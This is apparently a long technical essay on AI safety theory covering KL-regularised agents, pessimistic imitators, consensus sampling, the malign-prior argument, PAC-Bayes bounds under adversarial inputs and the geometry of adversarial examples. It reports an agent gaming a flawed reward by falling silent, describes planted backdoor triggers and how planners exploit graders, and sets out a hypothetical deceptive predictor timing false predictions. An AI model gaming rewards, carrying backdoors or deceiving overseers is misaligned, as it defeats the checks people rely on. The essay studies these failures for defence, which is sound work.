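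A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues suspect that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, though they did not measure the rate. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts.

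In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. A small average divergence per token is therefore no sign of safety, and the paper advises developers to look at the total divergence.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can easily push an imitator into silence, a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. In the theorem, however, the dangerous behaviour is simple because a short program can search for whatever maximises utility. Silence is simple for other reasons, and the paper states that this step has not been confirmed.

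In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples for image classifiers, with the faulty reward in place of the classifier's error and the KL budget in place of a limit on changes to the image. The same commenter suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well, since a conversation that looks normal token by token may look odd as a whole. Another questioned whether imitation is the weaker guide in new situations, because an agent that can extrapolate past rewards can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third replied that goals carry over further than methods, since one might reward a cure for malaria even if it took steps no person would have thought of.

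### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator ranks its hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. Suppose three hypotheses remain, which give turning left probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and turning right probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The imitator turns left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks the demonstrator what to do.

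As long as the true demonstrator is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a KL budget relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrator. This prevents the failure that the twins cause in the theorem's proof. When E happens, the twin ν′ predicts that the demonstrator will maximise U, but ν, which has more weight, still predicts ordinary behaviour. A twin can't raise the minimum probability that the remaining hypotheses give an action. It can only cause a disagreement, which makes the imitator ask for help.

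The repaired guarantee is still only a KL guarantee. It rules out actions the demonstrator never takes, but as calculated earlier, even a budget of one nat can turn a one-in-a-million mistake into a common one.

Caution is also expensive. Let w be the initial weight of the true demonstrator. To keep the demonstrator among the remaining hypotheses with 99% probability, α has to be at most w/100. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda bound the requests for help by adding up the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step. The expected total is at most

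|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, w at one in a million and α at one in a hundred million, the total is about 5 × 10^31, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any system will run. Error bounds for ordinary Bayesian prediction grow with log(1/w), which is only 20 bits here. Since α has to shrink along with w, the bound for the pessimistic imitator grows with the fourth power of 1/w. For a demonstrator with a complexity of 300 bits, it exceeds 2^1,200.

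Another theorem bounds the probability of a bad event when the imitator takes over from the demonstrator. With the same w and α, the bound is below one only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−16 billion), so the theorem gives no protection against ordinary rare accidents.

Actual performance can be far better than these bounds. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the agent and ran for 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,000 called for a recommendation. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left. But the researchers had deliberately included the true demonstrator among the hypotheses. Real people may not match any hypothesis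 exactly, and the theorems don't cover that case.

Nobody has applied the method to a language model, because nobody knows how to compute the set of plausible hypotheses efficiently. An ensemble of separately trained models might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, because the ensemble might lack a hypothesis that would have prevented one. They also accept that an agent limited to what people might do could achieve much less than a superhuman system.

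### Agreement and pessimism in later work

Work from 2025 and 2026 has developed parts of this remedy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent that faces two unfamiliar actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot learn which is which by trying one without risking low reward forever. The paper proves that if the agent can ask a mentor for help, its average reward approaches the mentor's and its requests become ever rarer, even when mistakes are permanent and no situation occurs twice.

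The agent needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and what it learns in one situation must carry over to similar ones. The bound on its total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, reducing the bound on the average shortfall per step by a factor of ten takes 10^22 times as many steps.

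*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several complete models, some of which may be malicious. Suppose at least s of the k models are safe, but nobody knows which. In each round, the algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. For any definition of unsafe output, the algorithm's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

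One experiment used images from three sources for 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would have returned such an image a third of the time. The algorithm never returned one, and it abstained 37% of the time with one round but never with four. With only 30 prompts, this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The malicious source was also easy to catch, because it assigned its own images a probability of one.

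The method needs safe models that often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. This overlap may shrink exponentially with text length, in which case the algorithm nearly always abstains on long texts. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against planted backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. A backdoor would have to be present in more than k − s of the models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models at once.

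Other researchers apply pessimism during training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate parts of a human preference dataset and combines them by a worst-case rule that favours what they agree on. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model pessimistic instead. Removing the KL penalty made the policy much worse with an ordinary reward model but better with the pessimistic one, even though the policy then moved far from the base model. In that experiment, an accurate or cautious reward mattered more than staying close to an imitator.

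*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to Cohen and colleagues, weakening the penalty wherever the base model is uncertain. On addition problems, this worked better than the usual penalty because it let the model explore. But Cohen and colleagues expect an agent to exploit the imitator's uncertainty in unfamiliar situations. Addition problems have definite right answers, so success on them does not show that weakening the penalty is safe when the reward is flawed.

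### Hypotheses that contain agents

Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs an optimizer in addition to the imitator. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator on its own would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a person. In 2016, however, Christiano had argued that a powerful predictor could contain an optimizer of its own, among its hypotheses. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expanded the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

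1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes.
2. The beings realise that predictors elsewhere may give weight to simple programs, including the one that simulates them. By controlling what their own program outputs, they can influence those predictors.
3. They pick a world where such a predictor informs important decisions, and output the data that the predictor would see there. They choose at random, and some of them happen to pick our world.
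4. For a long time their output matches reality. At an important moment, they output a false prediction that serves their aims, such as one that leads people to build an AI that works for them.

Whether this works depends on description lengths. The honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the predictor's data come from. The rival hypothesis has to specify a simple universe, the place where its inhabitants write their output, and which world they picked. Supporters of the argument think the rival could be shorter, because the inhabitants would choose only among worlds worth influencing. If it were 20 bits shorter, it would have about a million times the weight of the honest hypothesis. Data could not reduce this advantage before the false prediction, because both hypotheses predict the same things until then.

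Cohen and Hutter's main objection is that a hypothesis without the beings is simpler still. If the beings draw from some distribution over important worlds, another program can draw from the same distribution without simulating them, and it would not make deliberate mistakes. They add that including the beings saves no bits on locating the data, since the beings also have to pick the right place within our world. This seems to me the strongest objection, but it compares the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and changing the programming language can shift such a comparison by hundreds of bits.

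Another objection appeals to the error bounds. A review of Xu's essay points out that with enough data, Solomonoff's predictor does as well as the best program in any computable world, so hypotheses that keep making mistakes lose their influence. But the bounds still allow occasional mistakes. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), one participant relied on the limit on total error, and another replied that a hypothesis with aims of its own can predict well for as long as it likes and choose when to make its few errors. If the rival outweighs the honest hypothesis by 20 bits, one false prediction at the right moment adds only about 20 bits to the predictor's total loss, well within the regret bound. The same review notes that the guarantee doesn't apply if the world reacts to the predictions, because Solomonoff's predictor is not computable,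 so a world that depends on it isn't either.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* asks how the beings could carry out their plan. The universal distribution is not computable, so nobody inside a computable universe can calculate it or simulate someone who uses it. One reply is that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, so the beings might understand a predictor well enough to influence it without running it. Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff's predictor does not account for the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, which might leave it open to attack. Wyeth still doubts that the whole argument works.

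No physical system can run Solomonoff's method, so the argument matters in practice only if it extends to other predictors. Another reviewer of Xu's essay thinks it does, and that the danger arises in any system that favours simple explanations, treats hypotheses as statements about its own observations, and reasons well enough to estimate what other civilisations would do. Nobody has observed a trained system with all three properties behaving this way, and no experiment bears directly on the claim.

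The pessimistic imitator would offer some protection, because it asks for help whenever the honest and malign hypotheses disagree, provided it has kept the honest one. If the malign hypothesis has 2^100 times the weight, keeping the honest one requires α to be below about 2^(−100), which makes the bound on requests for help astronomical. The reviewer makes the same point about any system that pauses when its hypotheses conflict. Such a system has to tolerate small conflicts or it would never act, but hypotheses with overwhelming weight may then win.

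### Designs that do not search for errors

Some alignment researchers conclude that the design itself is the mistake. In many proposals, a planner suggests plans and a grader rates them. If the planner is optimized only for high ratings, it will tend to pick plans that the grader overrates, just as best-of-N sampling favours outputs that a reward model overrates. These researchers argue that improving the grader will not solve this, because a capable planner that has a model of the grader can target its remaining weaknesses. They expect the same problem even with modest goals such as planting flowers.

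They illustrate the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever their mother would rate as hard work, while the other wants to work hard. As long as the mother is cleverer than both, the two behave alike. Once they are cleverer than she is, the first child gains from every flaw in her judgement, while the second has no reason to look for flaws. Developers should therefore use a grader only during training, to give the system its own aims, rather than build a system that searches all possible plans for the highest grade. An average guarantee would then be worth more, because the system's plans would not be selected for exploiting the grader's mistakes.

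But training is itself a search for high grades. The Mixtral agent learned to stay silent because silence scored well and the training algorithm reinforced whatever scored well. The agent did not compare plans or consult the sentiment model when it chose its words. A design can therefore exploit the grader's errors even if none of its components looks for them, although the search ends when training does, and developers can examine the result before they release it.

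## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say about chosen inputs?

After training, a developer knows how many training examples the system gets wrong. A PAC-Bayes bound uses this count to limit the system's average error on new inputs, and the limit is tighter when the learned rule is simpler. The limit may not hold when an adversary chooses the inputs.

### The standard bound

A learner chooses among hypotheses, which are candidate rules such as "the network with these parameters". Each hypothesis h has its own failure set Fₕ, the examples it mislabels, and its error is P(Fₕ), the probability that a new example from the reference distribution P falls in that set. Before anyone sees data, the designer fixes a prior π, which gives each hypothesis a weight. The learner then receives n labelled examples, drawn independently from P, and chooses a posterior ρ, a new set of weights usually concentrated on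 hypotheses that fit the data. To make a prediction, the system draws a hypothesis from ρ and applies it.

Let t be the share of training examples that hypotheses from ρ get wrong on average, and let r be their average error on new examples. The version of the theorem in Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

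kl(t, r) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The left side is the KL divergence between two coins with biases t and r, t ln(t/r) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − r)). It is zero when r equals t and grows as they move apart, so the inequality limits how far the true error can exceed the training error. KL(ρ‖π) measures how far the posterior ρ is from the prior π, in nats. Since the bound holds for all posteriors at once, the learner can use any method to search for a good one.

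In the Occam version, the learner picks a single hypothesis h from a list, and KL(ρ‖π) becomes ln(1/π(h)). If the prior is 2^(−K(h)), each bit in the description of h adds about 0.69 nats to this term.

This version has a short proof when h makes no training errors. A hypothesis with an error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Now allow each hypothesis a probability of π(h)δ of misleading us in this way. The prior weights sum to at most one, so these probabilities sum to at most δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to π(h)δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis without training errors has an error of at most

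(ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

In practice, researchers replace K(h) with the length of an actual compressed file, which gives a valid but usually looser bound.

### An example with a million training examples

Suppose a system makes no errors on a million training examples, the KL term is 10,000 nats and the confidence is 95%. The right side of the theorem is then (10,000 + 10.6)/1,000,000, or about 0.01. Because t = 0, the left side is ln(1/(1 − r)), so the error r is at most about 1.0%. For a single hypothesis, 10,000 nats correspond to a description of about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes.

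The version of the theorem matters a good deal. For the same numbers, a simpler square-root form given in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) yields about 7%, while another common form, used in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023), yields 28%.

The bound of 1% involves three kinds of averaging, and someone who controls the thing averaged over can get around each of them.

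| The bound averages over | What it permits in the example | Who could exploit this |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | A false bound for up to 5% of samples | Someone who supplies training data |
| Hypotheses drawn from the posterior | One draw in a hundred that fails on every input | Someone who sees which hypothesis the system drew |
| New inputs from P | Failure on 1% of inputs, every time they occur | Someone who chooses the inputs |

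The Occam version of the bound covers a single hypothesis, so it doesn't average over hypotheses. A majority vote weighted by the posterior also removes the random draw, but its error can be up to twice the posterior's average error. The vote fails on an input only if hypotheses with at least half of the posterior's weight fail there, so if the average error is 1%, the vote can fail on up to 2% of inputs.

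### Which one percent?

Suppose a classifier reads traffic signs without any training errors, and we add an exception that makes it report a speed limit of 80 whenever the picture has a yellow square in the corner. If such squares appear in one picture in ten million, a sample of a million pictures has about a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the altered classifier has no training errors either. If the exception takes 300 bits (208 nats) to describe, the bound rises only from 1.00% to 1.02%, even though anyone with a yellow sticker can now make the classifier fail at will.

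The failing inputs don't have to be simple either. Suppose the exception instead applies to pictures whose cryptographic fingerprint begins with 24 zero bits. Even if the fingerprint function takes 4,000 bits to describe, the bound rises only to about 1.3%. Such pictures have nothing visible in common, and most are as complex as any other picture. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find one in about 17 million attempts by changing unimportant pixels.

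A rule's simplicity affects its failures in one way, which helps the attacker. If the rule and the test for correct answers both have short descriptions, the first failure of any given length does too, by the argument about decidable failure sets.

The density-ratio bound shows that a small amount of selection can make the guarantee useless. At a density ratio of 100, which takes less than seven bits of selection, an error bound of 1% rises to 100%. More data would help, but slowly. With a KL term of 10,000 nats, certifying an error rate of one in a million takes about ten billion examples without a mistake.

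### Counting the worst input nearby

Adversarial versions of the bound change what counts as an error. Each input x has a perturbation set, the altered inputs an attacker may submit in its place. For images, this might be every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a small amount. A hypothesis makes a robust error on x if it fails on any input in that set. The robust error rate is the probability that the hypothesis makes a robust error on an input drawn from P.

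The standard theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, so it also covers this one. The training error is hard to compute, because nobody can check every neighbour of every training example for a large network. An attack program that finds no failing neighbour doesn't prove that none exists.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse derived bounds for particular attacks in 2018. As Xiao and colleagues explain, proofs of this type must limit how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. An attack also changes the input, because it adapts to the new weights. Farnia and colleagues therefore assumed that the loss never becomes too flat near the data, and their bound is infinite without that assumption.

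Xiao and colleagues removed the assumption by considering the network's lowest margin anywhere in the perturbation set, where the margin is the amount by which the correct class outscores its closest rival. A change in the weights cannot move this minimum by more than it moves the margin at some single input in the set, so they didn't need to predict how the attack adapts. Their bound has the same form as the ordinary one, except that the maximum size of an input, B, becomes B plus the size of the perturbation. It covers every attack within the set, but its values are useless in practice. For a standard type of image network on CIFAR-10, the bound exceeds a billion, although an error rate can never exceed one.

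Viallard and colleagues obtained small bounds by bounding an easier quantity. They drew random perturbations from a distribution that depends on the example, and measured either the average failure rate or whether any of 100 draws caused a failure. In their experiments, they generated perturbations by attacking the prior's majority vote and adding random noise to the result. The table gives their results for telling handwritten ones from sevens, with 5,000 examples for learning the posterior.

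| Training | Test inputs | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary | Attacked, with added noise | 26.3% | 57.7% |
| On attacked examples | Attacked, with added noise | 2.1% | 6.5% |

Viallard and colleagues prove that neither of these quantities exceeds the true robust error, so a bound on them does not limit the error that the best attack can cause. When they ran the standard attack without the added noise, the model trained on attacked examples had an error of 2.8%. This is still below 6.5%, but the theorem did not guarantee it.

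Mustafa and colleagues bound the true robust error. They use randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, to upper-bound the worst loss near each training example. Their bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were the first below 100% for neural networks under attack.

Recent work extends the approach to other models. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) derives a bound for majority votes that holds for all perturbations within a calculated radius. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) covers linear models and finds that a posterior designed for robustness consistently withstands attacks better than the ordinary one. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks that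 classify graphs, and its proof also depends on controlling how the worst margin changes with the weights.

All these bounds still average over the inputs that the attacker starts from. If the robust error is 1%, one photograph in a hundred has a failing neighbour. An attacker with 100,000 photographs can expect about a thousand suitable ones and needs to identify only one. The bounds also don't cover changes outside the perturbation set, such as the printed eyeglass frames.

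### When the attacker sees which hypothesis was drawn

Randomising over hypotheses can protect a system, but only while the attacker doesn't know which hypothesis was drawn. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three points on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and belong to class A. The rest are split equally between −1 and +1 and belong to class B. The attacker can move any input by up to 1.

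One classifier answers B only to the left of −1/2, and another answers B only to the right of +1/2. Each is wrong on a quarter of the inputs without an attack and on all of them under attack. For example, the attacker defeats the first classifier by moving the inputs at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0, and leaves the inputs at +1 in place because the classifier already gets them wrong.

Now suppose the system flips a coin to choose a classifier. If the attacker must act before the flip, they can shift an input at 0 left or right, but either shift fools only one of the classifiers. The attack on these inputs therefore works half the time, and the total error falls to 75%. If the attacker sees the result of the flip first, the error returns to 100%.

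Choosing the worst input separately for each hypothesis and then averaging gives an error at least as large as choosing one input for the whole mixture. Mustafa and colleagues use the larger quantity, so their bound covers an attacker who sees which hypothesis was drawn. They also show that randomness can be harmful against such an attacker. For a linear classifier, an attacker can shift the score by an amount proportional to the length of the weight vector. Random noise makes this vector longer on average, and an attacker who sees the noisy weights can use the extra length to shift the score further.

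Their bound still averages over the draws. If a company ships a thousand devices, each with its own draw, an average robust error of 1% allows up to ten devices to fail on every input, and an attacker who can choose the device would choose one of these.

### When is robust learning possible?

All of these bounds apply to an already trained system. They don't establish whether enough data always makes a small robust error achievable. In ordinary learning, a class of hypotheses is learnable from examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

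Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, whatever the perturbation sets. But the learner may have to be "improper", meaning that it outputs a rule from outside the class, such as a vote among several members. They constructed a class with a VC dimension of one for which every learner that stays inside the class fails, however much data it has. This includes the learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest robust errors on the training data, which is the formal version of adversarial training. Their improper method could require a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

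*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) shows that, up to a constant factor, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning does in the worst case. If some hypothesis in the class makes no robust errors, a number of examples proportional to d/ε, plus a term for the confidence, is enough to reach a robust error of ε, where d is the VC dimension.

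The learner trains one hypothesis on every subset of the training examples and takes their majority vote. Suppose we leave out one example and the resulting vote fails on some perturbation of it. Then at least half of the hypotheses trained without that example fail on this perturbation, while every hypothesis trained with it gets it right. A hypothesis's errors therefore reveal which examples were missing from its subset. But a class with VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of error patterns, too few to reveal much about so many subsets, so at most 60d of the examples can cause such failures. With d = 100 and a million examples, the expected robust error is at most 0.6%.

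A million examples have 2^1,000,000 subsets, so the theorem gives a sufficient amount of data but not a workable way to train a network. In practice, robustness often transfers poorly to new data. Xiao and colleagues cite a network whose robust error on new CIFAR-10 images was up to 50 percentage points higher than on the training images. The theorem also requires the learner to know the perturbation sets in advance, and its ε is still an average over examples from P.

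### Do neural networks favour simple rules?

An Occam bound is useful only if training finds rules with short descriptions. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis provided early evidence that it does, by setting the weights of small networks at random and recording which functions the networks computed. There are 2^128 possible functions from seven binary inputs to one binary output. If all were equally likely, almost none would appear twice, but simple functions appeared repeatedly.

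In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of this preference for simple functions and compared the resulting predictions with the functions that trained networks learned. They concluded that the preference is strong enough to offset the enormous number of complex functions, and that together with structured data it explains much of the networks' success on new inputs.

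The same preference can make networks fragile. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features, some simple and some complex, each predict the correct label. One dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half is enough to identify the class. They found that networks can rely entirely on the simplest feature. Someone can then reverse the network's answer by changing only the digit, even though the photograph still shows the correct class. Neither adversarial training nor combining several networks reliably fixed this.

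An Occam bound would be tighter for the fragile rule, because a rule that reads only the digit has a shorter description than one that also checks the photograph. Pictures in which the two halves disagree have zero weight under P, so they do not affect the guarantee.

These datasets were designed to contain a misleading shortcut, and in other problems the simplest predictive feature may also be the most reliable. But the effect does not depend on one particular dataset. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

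### Bounds for large language models

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees no more than a trivial method such as random guessing would achieve. For a long time, all bounds for realistic neural networks were vacuous. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained a nonvacuous error bound of 16.1% for a randomised network with a test error of 3.4% and a KL term of 5,144 nats. When they trained the same type of network on random labels, which contain nothing to learn, the KL term rose to 201,131 nats and the bound to 135%.

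Language models are harder to bound because they have billions of parameters. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds by compressing the models heavily. But Than and Phan point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) that such bounds apply to the compressed models, such as LLaMA 2 with two bits per weight, and not to the originals.

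A non-vacuous bound can still be weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.8 bits per token for GPT-2 Small. The model's measured loss was 7.4 bits, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 15.6 bits.

A PAC-Bayes bound can be much tighter when it covers only a small change to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) started from Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and trained a strong version by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They then taught its skills to a copy that could differ from the base model in only a few adjustable numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. Their prior gives more weight to updates with shorter descriptions, and the base model doesn't count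 toward the length. Their formula implies that the update for mathematics takes up roughly a kilobyte.

They tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million examples for each. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed model's measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The compressed copies kept only 84–97% of the stronger model's performance.

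Zhu and colleagues state that the bounds hold only if users' tasks come from the same distribution as the training data. The base model must also be independent of the training examples, which is hard to ensure if those examples are public questions that may have been in its original training data. A gap of six points is also large for a safety guarantee, because a model with no measured errors could still fail on 6% of inputs without violating the bound. A developer who can set aside 10,000 fresh test questions gets a tighter guarantee without compressing anything, with a margin of about 1.2 points at 95% confidence.

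The same theory applies to prompts if we treat each possible prompt as a hypothesis. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and equal weight for all prompts, a 50-token prompt has a complexity penalty of 576 nats. Even if the model makes no mistakes on 500 examples with that prompt, the theorem only guarantees an error rate of at most 69%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors, which can reduce the penalty if they favour the kinds of prompts that work.

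*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies these bounds to safety oversight, in which one language model judges another's outputs. It compares several forms of the theorem and finds that the generalised Catoni bound gives the tightest guarantees. But these guarantees don't apply to outputs that a developer chooses by best-of-N sampling with the judge's ratings. If the developer chooses each output from 100 candidates, a certified error rate of 1% no longer limits how often the judge is wrong about the chosen output.

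## Why do rare errors lie so close to ordinary inputs?

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, often by too little for a person to notice. The adversarial PAC-Bayes bounds count such inputs as errors, but they don't explain why a network that seldom errs on ordinary pictures should err on almost identical ones. Geometry explains part of this, because in a space with many dimensions even a very rare set of failures can lie close to nearly every input. But the geometric theorems apply poorly to photographs, and trained networks are more fragile than geometry alone would make them.

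### The first adversarial examples for image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network labelled correctly and used an optimisation method to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They made AlexNet, an image network, label unrelated pictures "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a typical image file.

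Random changes did far less harm. One small network for handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.6% on new digits. Distortions designed to cause errors, averaging 0.058 in size, made it misread every digit in its training set, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues therefore pictured the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Examples made for one digit network also fooled others, between 2% and 87% of the time depending on the pair.

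Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks err because they are too linear, not because they are too irregular. Suppose a network's score is the sum of n input values, each multiplied by a weight of the same size. If every value changes by the same small amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score moves by about √n times the effect of one change. If an attacker matches each direction to the sign of the weight, nothing cancels, and the score moves by n times that effect. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's change moves the score about 388 times as far as a random change of the same size.

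### The distance to a rare failure

A linear boundary also shows how close a failure set of a given weight must be to ordinary inputs. Let the reference distribution P be Gaussian, with n independent values that each have mean zero and standard deviation one. Suppose the failure set F is a half-space, consisting of all inputs whose first value x₁ is above some threshold t. If P(F) = ε, then t = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε), the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. An input with x₁ below t lies at distance t − x₁ from F. Since x₁ is above zero for half of all inputs, the median distance is t.

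No other failure set of the same weight can have a larger median distance. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if we enlarge a set by adding every point within a given distance of it, a half-space gains less weight than any other set that starts with the same weight. Enlarging our half-space by t gives all inputs with x₁ above zero, which have a weight of one half. Enlarging any other F by t therefore gives a weight of at least one half, and so

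median distance to F ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

The number of dimensions, n, doesn't appear in this bound, but a typical input has a norm, or distance from the origin, of about √n. For the colour picture this is 388.

| Failure rate ε | Largest possible median distance to F | Share of the typical norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 4.8 | 1.2% |
| One in a billion | 6.0 | 1.5% |

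Cutting the failure rate a million-fold, from 0.1% to one in a billion, only doubles the distance. For tiny ε, the quantile grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln(1/ε), so each further gain in distance requires a far greater reduction in the failure rate. The bound reaches a tenth of the norm only when ε falls to about 10^(−329). A billion tests without a failure certify a failure rate of about three in a billion, which gives a bound of 5.8.

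Most inputs are not much farther from F than the median input is. Adding 2.3 to any distance in the table gives a distance from F that includes 99% of inputs. At a failure rate of 0.1%, nearly every input has a failure at a distance of at most 1.4% of the typical norm. Such distances would be unsurprising in three dimensions, where the typical norm is only about 1.7 and a distance of 3.1 is large. The bound sets no limit on the distance if P(F) is zero.

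### An experiment with two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the geometric explanation in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a task with an exact right answer. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. They trained it on 50 million points and saw no errors on 20 million new ones.

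An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Although errors were extremely rare, a typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other typical point. When the experiment was repeated with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

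They also proved a version of the isoperimetric bound for spheres. For any model, the average distance to an error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)/√n. They then trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances were close to the largest the theorem allows. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as a much simpler one.

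The simpler design's boundary is an ellipsoid, so one can check exactly whether it makes any errors. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect solution. With a million examples, its estimated error rate was at most about one in a hundred billion, but the ellipsoid had the wrong width along well over half of its 500 axes. These mistakes cancelled for typical points, but an attacker could exploit them by moving a point along the faulty axes.

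In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. Its average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The training objective rewarded greater confidence on typical points, and the changes that increased this confidence made the network's worst-case performance worse.

### Errors in noise

Real pictures don't come from a Gaussian distribution or a sphere, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the geometry to real image networks by adding Gaussian noise to pictures. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error lies at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) from the clean picture. Suppose σ is 0.1, μ is 1% and the picture has 3,072 values, as in the CIFAR-10 collection.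 The noisy copies typically lie at a distance of 5.54 from the clean picture, but the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer.

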